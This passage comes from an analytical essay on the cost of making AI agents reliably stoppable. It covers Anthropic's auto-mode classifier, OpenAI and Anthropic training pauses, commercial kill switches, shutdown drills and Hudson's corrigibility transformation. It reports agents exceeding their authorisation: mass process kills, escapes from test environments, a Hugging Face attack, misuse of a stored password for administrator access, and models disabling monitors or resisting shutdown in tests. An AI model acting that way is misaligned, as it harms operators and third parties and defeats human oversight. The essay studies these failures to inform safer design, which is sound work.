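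An interruption also comes later than a refusal. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran. A person relying on interruption would have had to notice the commands and react in time to prevent the damage. Summer Yue couldn't do that when her agent started deleting her email.

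People can only interrupt an agent they are watching. Most turns are short enough to watch, with a median of about 45 seconds, according to the notes on Anthropic's study at jc-aiwiki. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that it came partly from users' growing trust and not only from better models. Nuro, which develops self-driving vehicles, goes much further and uses Claude Code for research agents that work overnight and have changes ready for review by morning. Users can't interrupt one of these agents if it goes wrong while they are asleep.

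### Replacing the user with a classifier

Anthropic responded by making *auto mode*, in which the classifier replaces most permission requests, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August. In October, it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a design in which actions with little potential for harm, such as reading files, go ahead without a check. For the rest, a classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, then reasons at more length about anything it flagged. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to approve an action.

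In tests on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since then, but still advises people to review important changes to live systems themselves. It called auto mode "arguably a regression" for somebody who already reads every request carefully.

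When the classifier blocks an action, Claude keeps working and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops Claude and hands control to the user. If it can't ask the user, it ends the process. This doesn't test whether Claude is disposed to stop, since Claude doesn't choose whether the limit applies.

Anthropic reports that, on its business plans, people who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes for review. If auto mode caused the whole difference, manual approval would reduce output by about 20%. But busier teams may have adopted auto mode first, and more code changes don't necessarily mean more useful software. Anthropic also stopped charging subscribers for the computing that the classifier uses, so it now pays that part of the alignment tax.

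These choices show that many users won't put up with frequent requests for approval, not that they want agents that ignore orders to stop. The rise in interruptions suggests that users value being able to step in.

### OpenAI's pauses and the withheld model

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that in August OpenAI paused some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that one part of the pause lasted two weeks and that the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

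A second pause followed in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found ways to escape, move between systems and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used. It also used the pause to improve its monitoring and shutdown systems.

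Outsiders have only partly checked that work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports on a review by METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety. The reviewers had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

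In late September, OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model, because it wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. Of all the developers' decisions in 2026, this one came closest to a choice between a capable agent and a controllable one.

The delay lasted about seven weeks. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. OpenAI describes it as its most capable model for complex professional projects, and says it beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of multistep work at a fraction of the cost. If keeping the model within its authorised scope had greatly reduced its capability, OpenAI would have struggled to release a stronger one so soon. But other improvements in the new version may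 hide a loss of capability. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait, because customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and gives a poor account of its work.

### Anthropic's pledge and its pauses

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when it will hold back a model. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

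This is what we would expect from the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a company with a close rival has more reason to cut back on precautions. It is also the clearest case in the 2026 record of a developer weakening a safety commitment because of competition. However, the change concerns pauses in model development and doesn't make any agent harder to switch off.

Six months later, Anthropic paused some AI training, although it had earlier said it wouldn't need to pause if its guardrails were followed (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). Both Anthropic and OpenAI had temporarily halted some reinforcement learning, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Anthropic's announcement, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), says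 its pause covered higher-risk training environments and lasted several weeks.

NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* gives more detail about the cause, citing the filing for Anthropic's stock market listing. An error had left a test environment connected to the internet, and four models reached real computer systems. One of them kept working on an impossible task. It found a stored password, used it to gain administrator access to another organisation's system, and changed settings there.

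Anthropic found no evidence that the models had tried to evade human oversight, so their behavior was persistence through an obstacle rather than resistance to shutdown. Customers usually pay for such persistence, but here it led to the suspension of some tests and some training. A developer that selects for persistence can therefore lose time as well as gain it, which the simple argument from competition leaves out.

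Anthropic has also delayed *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. Its chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the start had moved from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said that the company wanted to improve its alignment work and the security of its *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, and that no incident had prompted the decision. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), he would extend the delay if necessary. The delay was still in effect in early December.

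### Doubts about the size of the sacrifice

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, a six-week delay would use up nearly half its lead. But its position suffers less if its rivals slow down too. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) points out that safety problems had delayed OpenAI by about as long that autumn. Another asks whether the delay is a real sacrifice, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a set of models and have other uses for its computers.

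Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* takes this objection further, pointing out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training begins. Meanwhile, the company released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, ten days after Amodei first called for a slower pace, and new versions of its Fable and Mythos models in November. Tech Trenches still accepts that Anthropic moved something, because the delay also appears in the stock market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. In the same filing, Anthropic warns investors that pauses could delay revenue and leave the company behind its competitors.

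The September release does look like a response to competition. A few days earlier, The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) cited three people who said Anthropic was considering releasing a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum after the launch of GPT-6 Astra. A company can slow its research while rushing to release products, so a pause in training is poor evidence of what it will do when a safeguard threatens current sales.

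Tech Trenches also mentions an earlier delay that caused a more obvious loss. According to Amodei, Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up a significant part of a several-month lead. Anthropic had already built the model, so customers went without something they could have used, as they did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Delays and lasting losses

In Leike's terms, most of these decisions increased the time-to-deployment tax. A few could also leave later models less capable, or have costs that recur:

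| Decision | Immediate loss | Possible lasting loss |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses in August and September | Weeks of training | Frontier training now takes place without internet access |
| OpenAI withholding GPT-6.1 Astra | About seven weeks' use of a newer model | None known |
| Anthropic delaying pretraining | At least six weeks | None, if the model turns out as good |
| Anthropic moving staff to alignment and related work | Their work on capability | Continues for as long as they stay there |
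| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Two weeks' help from its newest model | Recurs with every frontier model |

The bar on internet access could lower performance directly. An agent that has practised only on stored copies of websites may do worse on live ones, which change and fail in unexpected ways. OpenAI could make up for some of this with good simulations, but they would add to its development costs. Neither company has published an estimate of how much such restrictions reduce capability, so this possible loss remains unmeasured.

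Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to projects that include alignment. This is a development tax, though some of the new work might also make the models more useful, as happened with InstructGPT.

For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. If it trained such a model every 90 days, its researchers would be without the newest one for this work about 16% of the time. They could still use the previous model, so if the new one made them 10% faster, the wait would slow them by only about 1.5%. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides for itself which research qualifies.

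OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore shown that they will accept delays of weeks, and in the case of Mythos about four months, even with a competitor close behind. Neither has knowingly accepted a permanently weaker agent in order to get one that stops more reliably. OpenAI came closest when it refused to release GPT-6.1 Astra, but that refusal lasted only until it had a model it considered both better behaved and more capable.

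## Whether customers trust and pay for agents that stop reliably

A developer could recover the cost of making an agent shutdownable if customers gave the agent more work or paid more for it. Companies that sell off-switches for agents claim that customers deploy more agents when they can stop them reliably. Experiments support part of this claim, because people are more willing to use an imperfect machine when they have some control over it. But most of these experiments let people make small corrections rather than stop the machine, and they don't measure how much people would pay for control.

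### Control over an imperfect forecast

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict how 20 high school students had ranked in a maths test, given nine facts about each student. Participants earned a bonus for accuracy and could use a statistical model instead of their own judgement. They knew that the model was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. In the first study, which had 288 participants, the share who chose the model depended on whether they could change its forecasts:

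| What participants could do to the model's forecasts | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% |
| Overrule 10 of the 20 | 73% |
| Adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |

Overruling is the closest of these to stopping an agent, although participants then had to supply a forecast of their own.

In a second study with 816 people, 47% chose to use a model when they couldn't change its forecasts, and 70% did when they could. The amount of control made little difference, with 71% choosing the model when they could adjust each forecast by 5 or 10 percentiles and 68% when they could adjust it by only 2. If customers for AI agents are as easily satisfied with limited control, a developer could get most of the commercial benefit of a reliable stop button from one that works badly.

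A third study tested whether people still wanted the model after using it and learning how large the errors were. Among those who had been able to change its forecasts, 30% chose to rely on the model alone in the next round, compared with 12% of those who hadn't. Early control may therefore lead people to hand over more later, as experienced Claude Code users do when they turn on automatic approval. But part of the difference may arise because people who couldn't change the forecasts made none of their own in the first round, so they never saw how inaccurate their own forecasting was.

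Control also affected accuracy. In the second round of that study, the average error was 18.2 percentiles for people who used the model alone, 17.9 for those who could adjust it by up to 10 percentiles, 20.3 for those who could adjust it freely, and 24.5 for those who ignored it. We can roughly combine these errors with the shares from the second study. If 47% of people use an unchangeable model and the rest ignore it, the average error is about 21.5. If limited control raises the share to 70%, the error falls to about 19.9. If people need unlimited control to reach 70%, the error stays at about 21.5, because their adjustments cancel the benefit of wider use.

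Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, found a similar effect in a different task, predicting hourly bike rentals. Among people who couldn't change the model's predictions, 51% chose to use it, compared with 74% of those who could shift them by up to 50 bikes. Showing people how the model worked made no significant difference.

### Interrupting and overriding agents

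Unlike a forecast, which has no effect until somebody acts on it, an agent can do damage before its user reacts. Newer studies therefore examine how people want to share control with an agent. In an experiment in *Controllable Complementarity* (2025), people worked alongside an AI partner in a shared workspace and could encourage or discourage particular behaviours. Most chose a partner they could control over one with fixed or hidden settings, and they judged the controllable partner more predictable and more effective.

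*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) studied people using a language-model agent for everyday tasks such as booking flights. They could step in while the agent planned and acted. According to *Delegating or Doing?* (2026), such agents were valuable when the plan was good and users stayed involved, but users easily lost trust when a plan only looked plausible. Being able to intervene may therefore lower users' trust in a bad agent, which helps the customer but not the seller.

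*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 289 American adults about 45 possible uses of agents, from booking travel to emotional support. People who trusted the agent more wanted it to do more. In their written answers, participants often wanted the agent to do much of the work while a person kept some oversight or the final decision. These are stated preferences about imagined agents, and the survey's price questions were about automating a task, not about the ability to stop the agent.

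The most direct test of a stop control comes from the business software company SAP. Paimann, Valarini and Juhl (2026), in *Human-AI Agent Interaction in a Business Context*, showed 107 people who use AI at work pairs of screens for an agent that helps load trucks. The screens varied in three features, and participants made 1,139 choices between them, which let the researchers estimate how much each feature raised the probability of choosing a screen:

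| Feature | Rise in probability |
|---|---|
| Detailed information on the agent's progress, reasoning and sources | 37.8 points |
| Warning on low-confidence recommendations | 22.5 points |
| Button to stop or pause the agent | 5.1 points |

The stop button's effect could be anywhere from zero to about 10 points, and it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing several features. But when they had earlier asked 22 people to rank design principles, human control came first. People also emphasised stop mechanisms in interviews.

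The experiment probably understates how much customers value a stop button. Nothing went wrong while participants were choosing, so they never needed the button, and some may have assumed that they could stop the agent another way. A bad plan for loading a truck is also less alarming than an agent deleting files. Even so, the result suggests that customers won't necessarily pay for what they call important.

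The type of choice may also explain why the button mattered so little here when control mattered so much in the forecasting studies. People in those studies chose between a machine and their own judgement, whereas SAP's participants chose between versions of the same agent. Control might persuade hesitant customers to start using agents without helping one developer win customers from another. If every developer offered a similar stop button, the whole market could grow, but no developer could charge extra for the button.

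### The market for kill switches

The security company CrowdStrike launched its AI Kill Switch on 3 November 2026. An authorised administrator can use it to end a running agent, prevent it from restarting and cut off its access to the customer's network. According to CrowdStrike's announcement, the switch works first at a gateway and will "soon" work on the endpoint, the computer where the agent runs.

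CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, said Anthropic's enterprise customers had pushed for CrowdStrike's technology to be integrated before they deployed Anthropic's products, according to The Indian Express. If he is right, some customers made control a condition of buying. But the report includes no customer names or numbers, and Kurtz was talking about CrowdStrike's technology in general, not the new switch. He also called making agents safe to use "a massive market opportunity" for his company.

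Kurtz is well placed to hear what Anthropic's customers want, but he isn't independent. In September, CrowdStrike (2026) announced that customers could buy its software through Anthropic's marketplace with money they had already committed to spend there, and it announced a partnership with OpenAI the same day. The one customer quoted in the kill switch announcement, the security chief of Everpure, says that it "lets us say yes to more agents and more AI, faster". That is the claim at issue, but CrowdStrike chose the quotation and gave no figures for how many agents Everpure ran before and after.

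JetStream Security had launched a similar product in July, which shuts down one agent while the others keep running. In Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents*, JetStream's chief executive says that only 17% of organisations run AI at production scale and blames a lack of trust and control. The article gives no source for the figure. Even if it is accurate, high costs or disappointing results could also explain why so few do. JetStream also advertises the product as proof for auditors and regulators, so some customers may buy it to meet a legal duty rather than to deploy more agents.

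TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* lists comparable products from Straiker, Trust3 AI, Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco. It reports that businesses became somewhat more reluctant to deploy agents after the year's incidents, but gives no data. The number of sellers shows that many companies expect demand, but it doesn't show how much customers have bought.

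CrowdStrike has also acted on its expectations by agreeing to buy two AI security companies, Fiddler AI and Dreadnode, for a reported $495 million, according to IBTimes UK's *'You Stay in Control'*. Fiddler AI monitors the behaviour of AI systems and Dreadnode tests them for weaknesses, so most of what CrowdStrike is buying helps customers decide when to stop an agent. This fits a criticism by Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, another security company, who argues in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents* that the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop.

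All these products stop agents from the outside, so their sales would show demand for control but not for agents that are themselves disposed to stop. A customer could buy the most persistent agent available and rely on a kill switch to restrain it. The customer would then pay the security company for control, and a developer who had trained its agent to stop on request would earn nothing extra. Customers may not pay for that training until agents start interfering with the switches.

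### Revenue after the July incidents

The incidents of July 2026 might have lost the leading laboratories business if customers cared greatly about control, but OpenAI's reported revenue shows no sign of this. In August, The Business Times put its annualised revenue at over $40 billion (*ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*), and by late September Axios put it near $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*). Reuters reported more than $65 billion for Anthropic (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*), but that figure is for the end of July, before customers had much time to react.

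These figures are unaudited, and Axios relied on unnamed sources. The OpenAI figure rose by about 75% in under seven weeks, which is so fast that the earlier and later numbers may not measure the same thing. OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra in early September, which probably attracted customers whatever they thought of the incidents.

Rising revenue can also hide a loss. If the incidents had cost OpenAI 10% of what it would otherwise have earned, its revenue without them would have been about $78 billion instead of $70 billion, and the reported figures would still show a large increase. Those figures make a mass departure of customers unlikely, but they can't rule out a loss of that size.

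Customers worried about control also had few alternatives, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed incidents. A business with an annual contract might be unable to leave for months. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were research systems with reduced safeguards, not products that customers were using, so a customer could reasonably conclude that the incident revealed little about the agent it had bought. The revenue figures are therefore weak evidence that customers don't value agents that stop reliably.

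### A stand-down drill

Customers are more likely to pay for agents that stop reliably if they can check that the agents do. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a *stand-down drill*, which organisations would run before giving agents access to their systems. The organisation would tell an agent to stop, then check that it has stopped all activity and can no longer reach those systems. It would also run the drill on teams of agents.

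Groups of agents need their own test because agents can pass work to each other. In the Hugging Face attack, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined in. Even without such cooperation, a larger group is less likely to stop completely. If each agent independently stops 99% of the time, all the agents in a group of 20 will stop only 82% of the time, and all the agents in a group of 100 only 37% of the time.

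Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* gives a hypothetical example of a failure that a superficial test would miss. An operator suspends a military logistics system and the main interface confirms the order, but a second agent keeps redirecting shipments through a separate service. The article says defence programmes should show, under stress, that they can revoke authority from every delegated process. It also says that independent records should confirm the result and that operators should be able to continue essential work without the AI.

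A drill that revokes an agent's access and gives the stop order at the same moment can't show whether the agent would have stopped on the order alone. It may have stopped only because its tools no longer worked. To find out, a buyer could run the drill in two stages, in a copy of its systems where the agent can do no harm. The buyer would first give the order while leaving the agent's access in place, and record whether it stopped and how long it took. The buyer would then revoke access and check that nothing was still running. If the agent passed only the second stage, the buyer would have to rely entirely on revoking access to stop it.

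The number of drills also matters, because an agent that passes 300 in a row could still fail 1% of the time. Few buyers would run that many themselves, but an independent tester could run them once for each version of the agent and publish the results. Buyers would still need to run a few drills of their own, because the result depends partly on how they connect the agent to their systems.

Better testing could make reliable stopping profitable. In the earlier example, buyers who believed only half of sellers' claims would pay $2.50 a job for a perfect stop, less than the $3 it cost the developer. If passing a drill made them 90% confident in the claim, they would pay up to $4.50. Developers could also back their claims with money, which would cost less for those whose agents stop reliably. If a contract required ten drills a year and a $1,000 payment for each failure, a developer would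 expect to pay $100 a year if its agent failed 1% of the time and $2,000 if it failed 20% of the time.

Records of real failures would help buyers and insurers estimate how much money a stop is likely to save. In October 2026, three American agencies published voluntary practices for dealing with "control incidents", in which highly capable agents breach limits on their task or oversight without anyone directing them to. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* calls for organisations to report such incidents and near misses in a common format, including which boundary the agent crossed and how people contained it. An insurer with enough of these records could charge less to customers whose agents pass a shutdown drill, and the discount would show how much reliable stopping is worth to the insurer.

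### Sales data that would settle the question

The best evidence would be contract prices for agents that do similar work equally well but differ in how reliably they stop. If customers pay more for the more reliable agent after seeing the results of its shutdown drills, they are willing to pay for reliable stopping. Developers could also compare how often customers choose each agent when considering both. They would need about 780 such choices to distinguish a 55% share from an even split. A large developer could collect that many, but outsiders could not without access to its sales records.

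A company that sells kill switches for AI agents could test whether having one leads customers to deploy agents more widely. It could offer the switch to a random half of its interested customers immediately and to the rest six months later, then compare how many agents each group runs in the meantime. It should also compare what the agents are allowed to do, since a customer might run the same number of agents but give them access to payments or live databases. If the first group deployed no more agents than the second and gave them no riskier work, Kurtz's claim would look much weaker.

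Researchers without sales data could extend SAP's experiment by adding a price to each screen. If a stop button raised the probability of choosing an agent by 5 percentage points and an extra $10 a month lowered it by 10, the button would be worth about $5 a month to customers. The researchers could also show participants how often the button works. If people would pay as much for a button that works 80% of the time as for one that works 99.9% of the time, developers could earn more by adding a stop button but not by making it reliable.

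## Designs that lower the cost of stopping

Customers may not pay much extra for an agent that stops reliably, but developers can reduce the drawbacks of building one. Better engineering around an agent saves work that an external stop would otherwise destroy. Some newer training proposals are meant to make the agent disposed to stop without making it worse at its job.

### Saving work so that an agent can resume

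When an agent that saves its progress is stopped, it loses only the work done since the last save. If stops come at random moments, the agent loses on average half the interval between saves, which is 30 minutes if it saves every hour and five minutes if it saves every ten. With one stop every eight hours of work, it loses about 6% of its time if it saves hourly and about 1% if it saves every ten minutes.

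Saving also takes time. If each save takes s minutes, the agent saves every T minutes and a stop comes every M minutes on average, the fraction of time lost is roughly

**s/T + T/(2M)**

which is smallest when T = √(2sM). If a save takes six seconds and a stop comes every eight hours, the best interval is just under ten minutes and the total loss is about 2%. If a stop comes only once a week, saving every 45 minutes keeps the loss below 0.5%.

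Saving work regularly reduces the part of the shutdownability tax incurred when an agent is told to stop. It may also remove one excuse for ignoring the order, though it doesn't change the agent's disposition to stop. In shutdown tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K3 gave unsaved or unsubmitted work as a reason to continue. Repeating those tests with automatic saving would show whether it makes models more likely to comply.

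The surrounding software should save the agent's progress, because the agent may have no reason to. For example, Orseau and Armstrong's safely interruptible agent doesn't plan for interruptions.

Several agent products already save progress, including CrewAI, Google's Gemini CLI and Nous Research's Hermes Agent. *Safe to Resume?* (2026), a paper on how returning an agent to an earlier state can break the continuity of its work, cites their documentation. Resuming from a save restores the agent's memory but doesn't reverse changes made outside the agent since then. Suppose an agent saves at 2:00 and pays an invoice at 2:05, and its operator stops it at 2:08. When it resumes from the 2:00 save, it has no record of the payment and may pay again. To prevent this, the software can keep a separate log of payments and check it before sending another.

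### Undoing actions and handing over unfinished work

Stopping an agent can also leave work unfinished, such as a database that it has only half moved. TechRepublic's *Reverse AI Agent Mistakes With Rubrik's Agent Rewind* describes a tool that the data security company Rubrik sells for reversing such changes. The tool records each action, links it to the prompt or plan behind it, and can restore files, databases and settings. This makes stopping partway through a job less disruptive. It could also reduce the time an agent spends waiting for approval, because an operator who can undo a change may be willing to review it afterwards. However, the article relies on Rubrik's own description and reports no test of the tool.

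Undoing an agent's change requires a copy that the agent can't damage. The accountancy body ICAEW advises businesses to keep backups on disconnected drives that the agent cannot access.

Some actions can't be reversed. An opinion article in Gulf News gives the example of an agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the instruction, so staff have to find out whether the payment has gone through before restarting anything. The article also recommends deciding in advance who can approve a restart. If that person is away for the weekend, even a stop that lost only five minutes of work could delay the job by two days.

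An agent can shorten these checks by listing what it has finished and what is still pending before it shuts down. Unlike saves and backups, this hand-over relies on the agent's disposition to stop, because the agent keeps running for a while after the order and could use the hand-over as an excuse to continue. The operator therefore needs a time limit, perhaps two minutes, after which an external stop ends the process. If an attacker may have taken control of the agent, the operator should skip the hand-over.

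### Stopping one agent at a time

MuleSoft, which sells software for managing agents, says that on most platforms the only way to stop a faulty agent is to shut down the *runtime*, the software it shares with healthy agents. Suppose 50 agents share a runtime and each does $20 of work an hour. Shutting down the runtime for half an hour loses $500 of work, while stopping only the faulty agent for that time loses $10.

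Some commercial kill switches offer this kind of selective stop. An operator can use MuleSoft's to halt a single request, a session, one agent or a whole account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). JetStream's revokes one agent's access rights, which the operator can restore later, Help Net Security reports. Both reports rely on the sellers' descriptions.

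Customers can do some of this themselves. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert recommends listing all agents, dividing them into small groups and giving each agent's work its own identity. Administrators can then cut off one agent's access without affecting the others.

Selective stopping makes an external stop less disruptive without changing how any agent responds to an order. It fails if the operator doesn't know which agent to stop. Axios reports that when Anthropic tested its monitoring with 40 simulated attacks, 20 went undetected in all ten trials and only eight were caught every time. Stopping one agent isn't enough if it has already passed its task to another, or if every agent has received the same bad instruction. In those cases, the operator may have to shut down the whole runtime, even though that stops every agent.

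### Redirecting an agent instead of ending its run

An operator may want to prevent one action but still have the agent finish its job. The security company Check Point argues that blocking the action is usually better than using a kill switch, according to the Finnish trade publication ETN. Check Point would immediately stop an agent that an attacker had taken over, but it considers agents that pursue their tasks too single-mindedly a much more common problem. It would block those agents' dangerous actions and offer them a safe alternative.

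ETN reports that, in Check Point's experiments, offering agents a safe alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking dangerous actions, and agents finished nearly as many tasks as they did with no security mechanism. Check Point ran the experiments in a research environment, not on a commercial product, and ETN gives no figures and doesn't name a paper. Check Point has a commercial interest in the result because it sells software for controlling agents while they run (Help Net Security, *Check Point unveils AI Defense Plane*).

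*Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Columbia University and the University at Buffalo, gives figures for a similar method. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to reorder a shirt. While looking in the user's email for a checkout code, the agent reads a planted message with instructions to buy something else. Software around the agent tracks where each product number came from. If the number came from the email instead of the order history, the software blocks the purchase and returns a message stating which rule the agent broke and where to find the right product, and the agent tries again.

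Summers and colleagues compared three responses to a forbidden action, using the model Qwen3 235B on AgentDyn, a benchmark of tasks with planted attacks:

| Response to a forbidden action | Change in task success |
|---|---|
| End the run | −36.2% |
| Say only that the agent has violated a security policy | −10.5% |
| Explain the violation and point to permitted information | +6.5% |

Almost no attacks succeeded with any of the three responses. Redirected agents finished 61% of tasks. If the changes are in percentage points, as they appear to be, unprotected agents finished about 54% and agents whose runs ended at the first violation finished about 18%. Redirection probably beat having no protection because it also kept the agent from being distracted by the attacks.

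The benefit would be smaller in ordinary use. Most runs in this test broke a rule at least once because the tasks contained attacks. If only 2% of a customer's tasks led to a violation, ending those runs would lose at most 2% of the tasks.

Other tests give mixed results. On one benchmark in *APEX* (2026), the defence blocked a planted command in all 2,040 cases, and the agent returned to its task after making one new plan in all but 11. Across all 5,486 attack cases, recovery failed in 322. But *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) found that TS-Guard, a guard that also gives agents feedback for replanning, lowered the average score on harmless tasks from 0.757 to 0.703, or about 7%. On another benchmark, Summers and colleagues found that overly strict rules made the model Kimi K2.5 finish fewer tasks.

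Redirection can also give attackers a new opportunity. If a system revises its plan using reports from several agents, a malicious agent could manipulate the new plan through its report. *Kaer* (2026) limits this risk by allowing agents to report only problems from a fixed list.

Redirection reduces how often an operator needs to stop an agent, but it doesn't make each stop less disruptive or the agent more likely to comply. An agent can be good at finding permitted ways to finish its task and still ignore an order to abandon it.

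### Hudson's corrigibility transformation

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, proposes a way to change the agent's disposition by modifying the goal it learns. The aim is an agent that accepts updates to its goal, including shutdown, but otherwise works as well as it would have done with the original goal. The method has three steps:

1. Give the agent a way to refuse updates at no cost, so that it has no reason to spend effort preventing them.
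2. Estimate how well each action would serve the original goal if the agent refused all updates, and reward the agent by that amount whether or not it refuses. The agent cares only about this immediate reward.
3. Add a small bonus for accepting updates.

The reward for taking action a in situation s is therefore

**Q(s, a, refuse) + δ × accept**

where Q is the estimated future value of the action if the agent refuses updates, δ (delta) is the bonus, and "accept" is 1 if the agent accepts updates and 0 if it refuses them.

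Consider the warehouse example again, where the agent can take a direct route and risk an interruption, or make a detour to a button that disables interruptions. With a bonus of 1, the choices are:

| Choice | Value under the original goal | Reward under the transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse interruptions | 40 | 40 |
| Direct route, accept interruptions | −30 | 41 |
| Detour to the button, refuse interruptions | 36 | 36 |
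| Detour to the button, accept interruptions | 36 | 37 |

With the original goal, the agent would refuse interruptions, or take the detour if it couldn't refuse. The transformed goal leads it to take the direct route and accept interruptions.

Hudson proves that the transformation doesn't reduce the agent's performance before the first request for an update. The proof assumes that the original goal places no value on its own survival and that the rest of the world treats the agent the same way whatever its goal. It doesn't cover what the agent loses by obeying. In the warehouse, the agent would still average −30 points, because the 41 is a training reward and doesn't measure completed work. Since the agent evaluates its actions as if it could refuse every interruption, it also has no reason to save its work before one.

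Hudson tested the method in two gridworlds. In the first, the agent could receive shutdown orders through an authorised and an unauthorised channel, and was supposed to disable only the unauthorised one. Agents trained with the transformation usually did this, while agents trained in other ways almost never did.

In the second, the agent earned rewards for picking fruit, but picking unripe fruit under supervision led to an update that made it pick only ripe fruit. The transformation came closest to the intended behaviour. Giving the agent a large reward for accepting updates worked almost as well, but that agent often ignored ripe fruit beside it and went looking for supervised fruit to get updated.

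Another test gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. The models were told that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected a plan to cheat. When also told they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. When told to pursue the transformed goal, they disabled it 1% of the time, and attempts to hide their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. They still tried to cheat 92% of the time, and the monitor caught nearly all of these attempts.

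This is encouraging evidence about whether the models accept shutdown. It doesn't measure the shutdownability tax, because no model could have finished the tasks honestly. Hudson also changed only the prompt, and small changes in wording had large effects in Palisade's shutdown tests. Training a model on the transformed goal might make the behaviour more reliable, but Hudson leaves that to future experiments.

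The method gives the agent no reason to avoid blocking an order if doing so has no downside for the agent. Hudson therefore recommends an off-switch that always leaves the agent worse off for interfering with it. The agent might also block an order by accident, or do serious damage before anyone gives one. Training could take longer too, because the agent has to refuse some updates early on to learn what refusing them is worth.

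Hudson thinks POST, which the DReST reward trains agents to satisfy, is worse for both performance and safety. A neutral agent can give too much weight to a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown order, as in the earlier paperclip example.

### Goals with a deadline

Another proposal, which Cullen and colleagues mention, is to give the agent a time-bounded goal, so that it prefers to shut down after a certain period. An agent that cares only about sales before Friday evening gains nothing by running on Saturday. But this doesn't make it more willing to stop before the deadline. If someone orders it to stop on Wednesday, it still loses two days of sales.

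A deadline also makes the agent ignore benefits that come after it. Suppose an agent with a one-day goal could spend two hours writing a script that would save half an hour every day. It won't write the script, because that would leave it less time that day. Over 20 eight-hour days, the script would have saved ten hours, so after subtracting the two hours spent writing it, the operator loses eight hours of work, or 5%. A longer deadline would reduce this loss but give the agent more reason to resist an early stop.

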